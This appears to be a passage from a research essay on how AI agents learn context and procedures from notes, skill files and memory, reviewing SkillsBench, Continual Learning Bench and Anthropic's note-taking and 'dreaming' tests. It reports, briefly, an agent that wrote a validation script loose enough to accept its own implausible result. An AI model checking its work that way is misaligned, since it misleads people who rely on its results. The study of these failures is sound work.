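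Some conventions have no underlying rule to learn. If the answer for each pair is arbitrary, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others, and neither notes nor training can help with pairs the agent has never seen. Much acquired context is arbitrary in this way. For example, no one could predict from the definition of an active customer that the company bans charts with two vertical axes, so looking it up is the right approach. The theorem matters most when a pattern exists but the model can't infer it from examples and nobody has put it into words, which may be true of many acquired skills.

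Even a correct rule may need judgment to apply, as Ryle's regress suggests, so writing one down doesn't guarantee a high α.

### Reading several notes at once

Real agents usually load more than one note. In the formula, *c* then stands for a group of items, and the model can respond better to the group than to any one of them. Suppose an agent reads in one note that it should check the margin against the ledger, and in another that the ledger is incomplete until the fourth working day. If it had only the first note, it would check too early, and if it had only the second, it would have no reason to check. With both, it can wait until the ledger is complete and then check.

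The theorem allows for this, since α includes whatever the model can work out from all the examples it reads together, so better reasoning raises α without changing the proof. But the software has to find every piece the model needs. The paper gives the example of an answer that depends on a chain of facts the model can't reconstruct. If the chain has six facts and retrieval supplies five, the agent can't determine the answer with certainty. Choosing the right group of notes is also harder than choosing one note, because 100 notes make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

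### Whether reading can carry out a learning procedure

The value of α depends on how well a model learns from what it reads. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises two main accounts of how this learning works. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the prompt to work out which task it faces. Ekin Akyürek, Johannes von Oswald and their colleagues later suggested that a model can imitate *gradient descent*, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce error.

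Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how reading can have the same effect as changing weights. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, an attention layer combines the current word with earlier text and passes the result to a layer with fixed weights. In a toy version that uses single numbers, the weight is 2, and the attention layer passes on 3 without the note and 4.5 with it. The output with the note is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the note, the weight would have to be 3 to give the same output, since 3 × 3 = 9. The note therefore has the same effect as raising the weight by 1.

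Dherin and colleagues prove that such an equivalent change exists for real transformer blocks under mild conditions, and give a formula for it. In a simplified network with specially chosen weights, the change matches one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, so a fixed network can carry out a learning procedure.

But the general equivalence holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, so it can't by itself show that the model has learned anything useful. The equivalent change also differs from one word to the next, and the computer never stores it.

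The Bayesian account is more specific about which tasks a model can learn this way. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with coin flips. An ideal model trained on coins with every possible bias predicts heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after seeing *h* heads in *n* flips. For a new coin, the prediction is 0.25 after 2 heads in 10 flips and about 0.21 after 20 heads in 100. The model adapts to the new coin although its weights stay the same.

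They show that some prompt can make such a model nearly optimal if the target is a single task that its training covered. They also describe two situations where prompting may not be enough:

- The target is a mixture of tasks. If each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, a long prompt makes the model settle on one bias, and it can't keep both possibilities open. Further training can solve this.
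- The task is substantially new and calls for behaviour unlike anything the model learned to produce in training.

The limit in the coin example may not apply to a language model, because someone can tell it that there are two coins, which a network trained only on flips couldn't understand. The limit on new tasks is more serious, though Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new for a model with such broad training. Writing a board report is surely familiar to it, and choosing what this board cares about may be a familiar kind of task with unfamiliar details. In that case, past reports and the board's reactions to them could teach the model something that nobody has stated as a rule.

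*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* replies that this kind of learning is lost when the text leaves the context window. External memory can put the text back so that the agent can repeat the lesson in every session, but each time the text uses tokens and takes up space that other notes could have used.

### Fast learning in context and slow learning in weights

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose combining saved experiences with further training. Their "modular memory" has a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. During work, the agent learns quickly by saving experiences and reading them back. In quiet periods, once enough experience has built up, the developers' software replays some of it to train the core model. The design borrows from a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus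 records events quickly and the cortex learns general patterns slowly.

They reject relying on context alone because long contexts are expensive, performance tends to fall as contexts grow, and a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. They also reject constant weight updates because these are expensive and risk catastrophic forgetting. Rare updates should reduce these problems, and moving some knowledge into the weights would leave less to retrieve.

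For the monthly report, the definition of an active customer would stay in the notes, where somebody can change it. A general sense of which changes matter to boards might move into the weights. But an analyst chooses only two lead items in eight weeks, which is very little to train on. An agent might have to pool experience from many reports or companies, which would make it harder to keep one company's preferences separate from another's.

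The proposal is an untested research plan. Dorovatas and colleagues say that what to store, what to forget and how to train safely on the stored material remain open problems. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* recommends a similar combination, with checks before each update and a way to undo bad ones.

### Eight weeks of work in tokens

Another answer might be to keep everything the agent has seen in one enormous context window. A rough estimate of its size starts with eight weeks of 40 hours, or 320 hours. Speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or 12,000 tokens an hour if three words make four tokens. The estimate for an agent uses an assumed rate of 50 tokens written per second and excludes everything it reads.

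| Record of eight weeks | Tokens per hour | Total tokens | Context windows of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst's reading, listening and writing, at the pace of speech | 12,000 | 3.8 million | About 4 |
| An agent's output in office hours | 180,000 | 58 million | 58 |
| An agent's output around the clock | 180,000 | 242 million | 242 |

Several developers already offered windows of 1 million tokens in 2025. A 10-million-token window would hold the analyst's eight weeks but not the agent's. A model also may not use text well even when it fits in the window. Norman Paulsen found that some models with windows of 128,000 tokens used only about 20,000 effectively. Newer models may do better, but somebody or something still has to select what the agent reads.

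Selection can happen when the agent writes its notes. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a model that controls a robot may rewrite its notes after each attempt at a task, but they can't exceed 32 kilobytes. That is about 8,000 tokens of English, or one token for every 480 in the analyst's record and every 7,200 in the agent's office-hours output. The model also has to separate what was true in one scene from what may help in others, because its instructions are to treat measured positions as evidence about a single scene and not as commands to repeat elsewhere.

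A tight limit on the length of notes favours recording rules over cases, since a one-line rule can replace hundreds of examples. But an agent that writes a rule too early may discard the details that would have shown the rule was wrong. For example, a remark by the finance chief in week two may seem trivial until an objection in week seven explains it.

Keeping the full log on disk avoids that loss, but the software must then find the right passage. *Memento-Skills* used 140 artificial requests to test a system that chooses among skill files. The system's first choice was the right file 60 per cent of the time, and the right file was among its first ten choices 90 per cent of the time. Loading ten files instead of one is therefore more likely to include the right one, but it fills the context window faster and leaves the model to decide which file applies.

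## Tests in which agents are given good written procedures

The formal arguments don't establish how well today's models use a text that already contains what they need. Researchers can test this by putting a correct and complete procedure in an agent's files. If the agent still fails, the cause can't be a missing note.

### What a skill file contains and how an agent uses it

A skill file usually comes as a folder. For the monthly report, the folder might contain:

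- a main text, with a name and a one-line description at the top ("Prepare the monthly performance report for the board") and instructions in ordinary English below
- the style sheet and last year's reports
- a script that compares every regional margin with the ledger

The agent reaches the folder through its *harness*, the software that connects a model to files and tools.

1. When a session opens, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill file in the context window, but not the instructions.
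2. A user asks for the October report. The model compares the request with the descriptions and opens the main text of the one that fits.
3. The model reads the instructions, such as waiting until the third working day to copy the subscription figures. It opens the style sheet only when it starts to write.
4. It runs the script, looks into any margin that doesn't match, and finishes the report.

Starting with descriptions saves space. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skill files, with a typical main text of about 1,200 tokens. Loading 100 of them in full would take about 120,000 tokens. About 60 per cent of the folders they could download contained only the main text, so most agents with a skill file have to interpret prose rather than run a script.

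### Files by experts and files by agents

Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data or comparing a hedge fund's holdings between quarters. They estimated that 81 of the tasks would each take a specialist at least an hour. Each task came with skill files that people had written for that general type of problem, and reviewers rejected files that gave away the answer. The instructions never mentioned the files, so the agent had to find them. A program then checked the result, and the agent failed the task if it failed any check.

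The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the files. The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved.

In another test, run with three of the combinations, an agent looked at the task and wrote a skill file without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that file.

| Model and harness | No skill file | Agent's own file | Expert's file |
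|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own files than with none, but not always because the files were bad. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never looked at the file in the second session. In one Claude Code run, the agent had worked out a correct answer but ran out of time while still writing its file. Other files contained bad advice. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, an agent wrote a script with such loose limits that it accepted its own implausible result. The expert's file included a second way to check the result.

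These agents also wrote their files before they had done the task, so the result says little about notes that agents write from experience.

In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found that procedure files written by a model often worked better than files adapted from human-written ones. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks for six roles, including project manager and data scientist, and 22 procedures, such as editing spreadsheets. In the first test, the software put the right file directly into the prompt, so the agent could not leave it unread. That probably explains part of the difference from SkillsBench's results.

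But in AFTER, the share of tasks that models got completely right rose by only 2.8 percentage points on average, even counting whichever version of the files suited each model better. The models had one attempt and no tools, so they had little opportunity to follow a procedure that involves checking and correcting. Some models also got worse. GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate on infrastructure tasks fell from 60.0 to 48.7 per cent with the better version.

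The average gain in SkillsBench is probably higher than most companies should expect. Reviewers dropped tasks where the files made no measurable difference, and they chose unusually good files, which scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for the average public file.

### Where skill files fail

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested whether the form of a procedure matters. They took five past runs of an agent and wrote them up in two ways, as a cleaned-up record of the steps and as a skill file. Then they gave one or the other to an agent working on matching tasks. These are the success rates for Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

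| What the agent got | Based on five successful runs | Based on five failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the steps | 45% | 28% |
| Skill file | 75% | 52% |

With neither a skill file nor the record, the agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The record included dead ends and irrelevant exploration, which could mislead the agent or use up its time. Across all comparisons, skill files had a smaller advantage of about 6 points. In all six pairings of agent and benchmark, agents did better with skill files based only on successes than with no file, and worse with files based only on failures.

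Jiang and colleagues also read a sample of runs to see what the skill files had changed. In 65.7 per cent of the cases with a skill file, they attributed the effect to "procedural anchoring", in which the file kept the agent to a reliable sequence of setup steps, tools and checks. The file mainly supplied a fact in only 4.5 per cent of those cases. If that holds generally, agents need help with steady execution more than they need information.

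But these files came from agents' own runs, so they may have contained little that an agent couldn't find out for itself. Experts' files sometimes supplied what agents were missing. In the flood-risk task, agents tried various statistical methods and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. With an expert's file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to run it, they passed 68.5 per cent of the time. Like the novices who learned where to look on a chick, the agents could do most of the work once they knew which method to use.

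Jiang and colleagues trace failures to five stages. The examples here apply their stages to the monthly report.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The file keeps noise or leaves out what matters | It lists every failed database query from September |
| Retrieval | The agent chooses the wrong file | It opens the procedure for the investors' report |
| Invocation | The agent opens the file but hardly uses it | It reads about the ledger check and doesn't make it |
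| Transfer | The procedure depends on another agent's tools | It uses a command that the new harness lacks |
| Abstraction | The procedure is too specific or too general for the case | It assumes five regions after the company has added a sixth |

Retrieval got much worse in large collections. When the number of available files grew from 5 to 100, the intended files fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent of those agents used. Yet agents completed about as many tasks as before. A related file sometimes helped, and finding the right one did not guarantee success. This needs more testing. As *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out, nearly all the evidence comes from agents that start with no memory and get a file somebody has picked for them. At work, agents have to choose from whatever people have installed.

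In 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, agents did worse with the experts' files than without them, though never by more than 7.4 points. Some files prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others recommended software that the agent couldn't debug. Files of short or standard length raised pass rates by about 20 points, while the longest raised them by 0.7, although only five tasks had files that long. An analyst writing a handover file for an agent might therefore do better to leave out anything the agent would get right without it.

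### Transfer to new tasks, roles and models

A procedure that works for one job may fail for a slightly different one. Belikova and colleagues tested this by having software revise skill files based on past attempts, then using the revised files elsewhere.

*New tasks.* Five systems revised files for working with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, once using a narrow set of attempts and once using a more varied set. With the narrow set, EvoSkill raised scores by 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lowered them by 2.7 points on new tasks. Hermes raised scores on new tasks by 18.0 points with the varied set. Only two of the ten combinations of system and set raised scores on new tasks by more than 3 points, so success on familiar tasks was a poor predictor of success on new ones.

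*New roles.* Revising the PDF procedure on project managers' tasks improved results on those kinds of tasks by 11.7 points, and revising it on data scientists' tasks improved results on theirs by 6.2 points. Swapping the two revised procedures lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Managers wanted summaries for executives, while data scientists wanted to extract data, so the two procedures had the same title but covered different jobs.

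In the test of transfer to new models, accuracy was 73.1 per cent with files based on several models' attempts and between 36.0 and 59.4 per cent with files based on one model's attempts.

H.D.'s learning was also narrow at first, but a person can see which parts of a file are too specific and rewrite them. A company could split the PDF procedure in two or state its purpose at the top.

### Reading a procedure without carrying it out

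In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that text works better for facts than for procedures. An agent usually acts on a retrieved fact about what a user wants, but it may understand a retrieved list of steps and still skip some. They call this failure the *text-action disconnect*.

In one example, an agent in a simulated house has to put two CDs in a safe, and it has a written procedure for moving several objects. It picks up the first CD and tries to take the second, but the simulator rejects the action because the agent's hands are full. The agent goes to the safe anyway and repeatedly tries to put away a CD it isn't holding.

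In this example, the agent ignored the simulator's reply as well as the written procedure. The reply was a plain fact about the present situation, so the written form of the procedure may not have caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues used small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and a stronger model might have noticed the reply.

Their remedy is a kind of memory that acts on the model's *activations* (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) instead of giving the model something to read.

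1. The model attempts each training task 16 times, and the software stores its activations from good and bad attempts. If every attempt fails, the software compares useful steps with repeated or invalid ones.
2. For a new task, the software finds the eight most similar old tasks and calculates the main direction in which good and bad activations differ.
3. While the model generates text, the software pushes its activations in that direction:

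$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the direction and α sets the strength of the steering. The weights stay fixed. In the CD example, an agent steered this way, with no written procedure, put the first CD in the safe and went back for the second.

The researchers compared average scores on four simulated environments, including the house and an online shop.

| Model | No memory | Written procedures | Steering | Both |
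|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 32.7 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 34.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 37.9 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Written procedures worked better than steering for all three models, which counts against the idea that text is a bad way to store a procedure. Adding steering to the written procedures raised scores by another 2 to 4 points, so the text seems to have left something out or failed to keep the model on track. But written procedures lowered the scores of both Qwen models in BabyAI, where an agent moves about a grid. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

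### Learning from unfamiliar documents

A skill file often describes a method that a model has already seen in training. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use rules that are new to them. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents on subjects such as the laws of an invented country, new programming languages and altered technical manuals. The model has to complete 1,899 tasks, with all the information it needs in the prompt. When the researchers withheld the documents, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. "CL" stands for context learning, and the test is separate from Continual Learning Bench.

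With the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed 20.5 per cent for MiniMax M3 in June 2026, and the highest result on Wizwand's *CL-Bench* page is 26 per cent. Stronger models have come out since June, so these figures may understate what agents can do now.

The scoring also makes the models look worse than they are. A model solves a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 24 per cent of the tasks. A manager might find its answers mostly right, but a board report with one wrong figure in every dozen would still be unusable.

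*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined to the task or the supplied text, so the information was almost always available. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models with such material and found that they did little better than giving the model the full text.

Dou and colleagues classified the errors, and many answers contained more than one kind. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3 per cent involved ignoring something in the documents and 61.5 per cent involved misapplying something in them. Stronger models ignored less, but they misapplied the documents about as often as weaker models did.

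One case looks much like the text-action disconnect, but in a much larger model than Zhao and colleagues used. Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from a manual, and the user demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. The model correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But its plan left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual required, as well as the drone's number and the destination.

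### How far a written procedure can replace practice

These experiments show how many failures a good procedure can prevent. In SkillsBench, the experts' files eliminated about a quarter of failures on average, and the share varied by field. None of the experiments compares reading a procedure with practising it.

| Field | Without files | With experts' files | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
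| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Industrial systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Each field has only 5 to 16 tasks, so small differences between fields mean little. Li and colleagues think files help most where specialist procedures were rare in the models' training, and less in fields such as software, where models have already learned the usual methods. In those fields, training has given models much of the skill that a person gets from practice. In finance, by contrast, agents failed two-thirds of the tasks even with a good file.

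The strength of the model matters too, but not in a simple way. These models all ran in the same harness, OpenHands:

| Model | Without files | With experts' files | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |

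The weakest model gained least, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the steps. That would fit the philosophers' point that instructions work when they break a task into things the reader can already do. MiniMax M2.7 with the files did slightly better than GLM 5.1 without them, so a good procedure can make up for some lack of ability. GPT-5.5 gained almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 despite starting higher, although strong models have less to gain if they already know the method. The harness also made a difference. With the same files, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8 per cent of tasks in Google's harness and 52.8 per cent in OpenHands.

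Judgment seems harder to convey in writing than rules. Dou and colleagues tested models on two kinds of legal task. In one, models had to find and apply provisions in a set of regulations, and every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks. In the other, they had to advise on a messy situation by working out who was involved and what the evidence was worth. They did much worse at this, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 points lower. The monthly report calls for both skills. A skill file can probably get a capable agent to check the margins and follow the house style from the first month, but it may help much less with choosing which change should lead.

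## Tests in which agents write their own notes

In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skill files they had written themselves, but they wrote those files before they had attempted the tasks. An agent at work can try something, see how it went and then write a note. Suppose an agent's draft of the monthly report gives customer growth as 6 per cent, and the finance chief replies that it should be 4. To learn from this unaided, the agent has to complete six steps:

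1. *Notice the error.* It treats the reply as a sign that its method was wrong, as well as correcting the number.
2. *Guess the cause.* It may have counted trial accounts as active customers.
3. *Check the guess.* It recalculates without the trial accounts and gets 4 per cent.
4. *Write a rule.* It records that trial accounts don't count, and how it found out.
5. *Find the rule.* A month later, in a new session, it opens the note before calculating anything.
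6. *Apply the rule.* It leaves out the trial accounts, even in a table that the note doesn't mention.

An agent that skips the check might record that the finance chief prefers cautious figures, and then make a different mistake in the next report.

### How much an agent gains by remembering

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested agents on six kinds of work: coding, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, epidemiology, forecasting sales and playing poker. In each, the agent works through a series of problems that share a hidden pattern, which a model can't have learned from its training but can discover along the way.

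In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The researchers gave the tables and columns obscure names, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

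Like Continual-ARC, the benchmark compares each system with a copy that starts afresh on every problem. Asawa and colleagues define the normalized gain as

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where the two *r̄* terms are average rewards and *r*_max is the highest average possible. Suppose an agent needs 3 queries per question with its memory and 9 without it. Its rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, so if the maximum is 1, it has achieved 0.4 out of a possible improvement of 0.6, a gain of 67 per cent.

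No system came near that across the six tasks. These are some of the results:

| Form of memory | Model | Average gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
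| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook and updates it after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Both models gained more from rereading their full history than from their own notes, so the notes must have left out or distorted something useful. The memory system Mem0 did as well as the full history by this measure. But each task contains only tens of problems, few enough to reread in full. Over eight weeks of work, an agent has to select what to keep, even if it selects badly.

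The tasks require agents to learn different things. In radio monitoring, the agent has to list the channels in use over 90 scans, although transmitters may go silent for long periods. This mostly tests context, because once the agent has seen a transmitter at, say, 395 MHz, it only has to keep it on the list. Poker tests strategy, because the agent has to work out how its opponents play and how to exploit that. The best system was Sonnet 4.6 with its full history. Memory helped it a lot in radio monitoring and hardly at all in poker or epidemiology, where misleading correlations seem to have fooled the agents. Memory also did little for coding, where much of what there is to learn is how the code is organised, but helped a lot in forecasting sales, which takes more than remembering facts. The results therefore don't show that agents learn facts but not strategies.

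Asawa and colleagues also distinguish stability from plasticity. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, and *plasticity* is the gain on later problems, once the agent has had feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so it seems to have learned each set of conditions and then lost the benefit when they changed.

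Written notes don't remove this trade-off. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that an agent that saves new records freely can adapt quickly but fills its memory with duplicates and contradictions, which make the valid records harder to find. AgentCL, another benchmark, tests memory with controlled sequences of coding, research and language-reasoning tasks. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the benchmark also tests whether agents can combine what they learned on different tasks.

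### How successive Claude models used a notes folder

The models in that comparison date from early 2026, and newer ones write better notes. In November 2026 Anthropic published experiments on its own models, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) describes in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* One experiment used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude started each question in a new session, with only a folder of notes carried over. After each attempt, it learned the correct answer and could write a note for later questions.

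| Model | What it wrote in the folder |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files, each with a few untested guesses |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with labels for which facts it had checked |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering future questions |

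Sonnet 4.6 got as far as guessing the cause of an error. Opus 5 was the first model to get from a wrong answer to a tested rule it could use later.

박정환's Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), gives the average rewards. Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without notes and 0.838 with them, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.644 and 0.833. Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82. If the highest possible reward is 1, the normalized gain was 53 per cent for the two newest models and nearly 60 per cent for Opus 5. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 43.6 per cent on this task in one continuous conversation. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but on this task good notes seem to help at least as much as a continuous conversation helped an older model.

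The notes are acquired context. Someone who knew the database could have told Claude in a sentence that electronics prices are in cents. But discovering and testing this took an ability that the newer models already had at the start of their first session. Training had made the models better at taking notes, which then supplied the facts about this database.

Detailed instructions could interfere with an agent's skill at taking notes. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved substantially after a general remark that they had a memory folder. When the instructions told them to record only failures, both lost most of that improvement, according to 机器之心. Correct answers are also useful because they confirm what a column means, but the rule kept the models from recording them.

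### What to record in a game

Claude's runs of the video game Pokémon Red tested strategy more. The player explores a large map, catches creatures and earns badges by winning battles. Each model had a folder it could read from and write to, and Anthropic compared the folders after about 10,000 steps.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 9 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
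| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time looking through them. Around step 10,000 it began a fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine, without making a move in the game.

Fable 5 left out of its notes anything that the screen would show, such as how much money it had. It wrote down its current goals, plans for coming battles, routes, and what it had worked out about the game. The routes are plain context, but the plans and lessons are closer to skill than the list of a database's columns is. Opus 5.5 kept similarly short notes and finished the game.

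Some of Fable 5's notes were not well tested. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Claude changed the timing of its key presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing whenever more than three attempts fail. Catching creatures in this game involves luck, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered. The rule does little harm if it is wrong, but an agent could adopt an expensive office procedure on equally weak evidence.

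The number of badges doesn't show how much the notes helped either. Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and might have won more badges even without notes. Running each model without its folder would have separated the effect of the notes from the strength of the model, as the gain measure does in the database task.

### Checking a note against the log

An agent may also write a wrong note and trust it in later sessions. Anthropic tested a remedy that developers call *dreaming*, in which an agent rereads its notes and logs between sessions, corrects mistakes and reorganises the material. They tried it on a wrong note about a landmark in Pokémon Red.

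The player has to cross Mt. Moon from its entrance in the west to its exit in the east. The player can fall down a ledge near the entrance but can't climb back up. Claude used the Pokémon Center, a building near the entrance, as a landmark, but wrote that it was on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. It walked on, fell down the ledge and ended up back on the road it had arrived by. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had just gone too far west.

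The researchers then started two runs from this point. In one, Claude first compared its notes with the session logs, found the mistake and rewrote the note. It went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. In the other, it kept the wrong note, went back to the earlier road three times and tried to give up. After receiving an automatic instruction to continue, it retreated to an earlier town, and it still hadn't reached the next city when the run ended, 机器之心 reports.

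This was a failure of context, because Claude was missing a single fact about where a building stood. But each time Claude fell, it had evidence against the note and explained it away. Asawa and colleagues saw the same habit in the database task, where agents often kept early mistaken beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. A review after work may help because the agent can compare the note with the whole log without also having to decide its next move. We can't tell from one pair of runs how often this works.

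### A wiki built from 350,000 files

Dreaming can also produce new notes. Anthropic bought the software company Stainless in May and used about 350,000 of its files, some 420 million tokens, to test whether agents could get to know a company by reading. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 wrote a *wiki*, a set of linked pages. They checked claims against the original files and merged duplicate pages, and each session built on the one before. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the files and scored the answers against a list of criteria.

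| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the finished wiki | 61% |

This is a test of context, and it resembles the way a newcomer gets to know a company. The wiki alone was never as good as search, presumably because even 128 sessions were too few to summarise everything someone might ask about. It was more useful as a guide to where to look, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question when Claude also had search. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, which is only an assumption, the company would have to ask 6,400 questions before the wiki saved as many tokens as it took to build.

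In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, written for the software vendor Hatchery, Kumar (2026) doubts that dreaming is worthwhile. Kumar reports that agents do best on the major memory benchmarks when they search their own raw logs, and that adding dreaming doesn't improve the results of strong models.

Anthropic's tests on legal documents suggest that whether a wiki helps depends on the question. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87 per cent with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. More than half of these questions required information from several documents, and many also needed judgment or arithmetic. The wiki brought no clear benefit on another task, where a single document often contained the answer. In a third case, Claude expanded ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times their total size instead of summarising them.

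In one of the legal tests, Claude came closer to learning a method. It had to write a brief on a simulated acquisition, and its first wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the brief needed. Several agents had overwritten each other's work in a shared table of contract terms. The researchers then had Claude review the failures, change its instructions for building the wiki and build it again. Claude worked out for itself that the contract terms mattered most, gave each contract its own page with a single author, and copied the terms word for word. 机器之心 reports that the next brief covered more of the facts. However, Claude had revised its method using failures on the same brief, so we can't tell whether the new method would help with a different acquisition.

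### Notes in prose and notes in code

Claude's notes on databases and mountains were mostly prose. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent that also wrote programs to record what it had learned. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules by playing. The controls stay the same from level to level, but the layout, the objects and the way to win may change. The software logs every move, and the agent can search the log any number of times.

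An earlier version of the agent kept all its notes in prose. It saw a bar on the screen and inferred that it had a limited number of moves. When it condensed its 2,416 entries into 106, it listed this guess under "confirmed mechanics". A rule in code is easier to check, because the agent can run it on the recorded moves and see whether the rule predicts what happened.

In the seven later runs, agents treated their scripts and their prose notes differently. They wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level, then rewrote 523 of them and abandoned 74 per cent. To rewrite a script, they had to decide what was still true. In one game, the agent kept five functions that contained the game's general rules and replaced four that depended on the old level, but it never deleted anything from its prose notes. In another game, the agent first wrote that the player was two cells wide, then wrote that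 this was a mistake and the width was one cell, and later went back to two. All three entries remain in the notes, and the agent never marked the wrong one as withdrawn. It could work with these notes only because it could check the width in the log.

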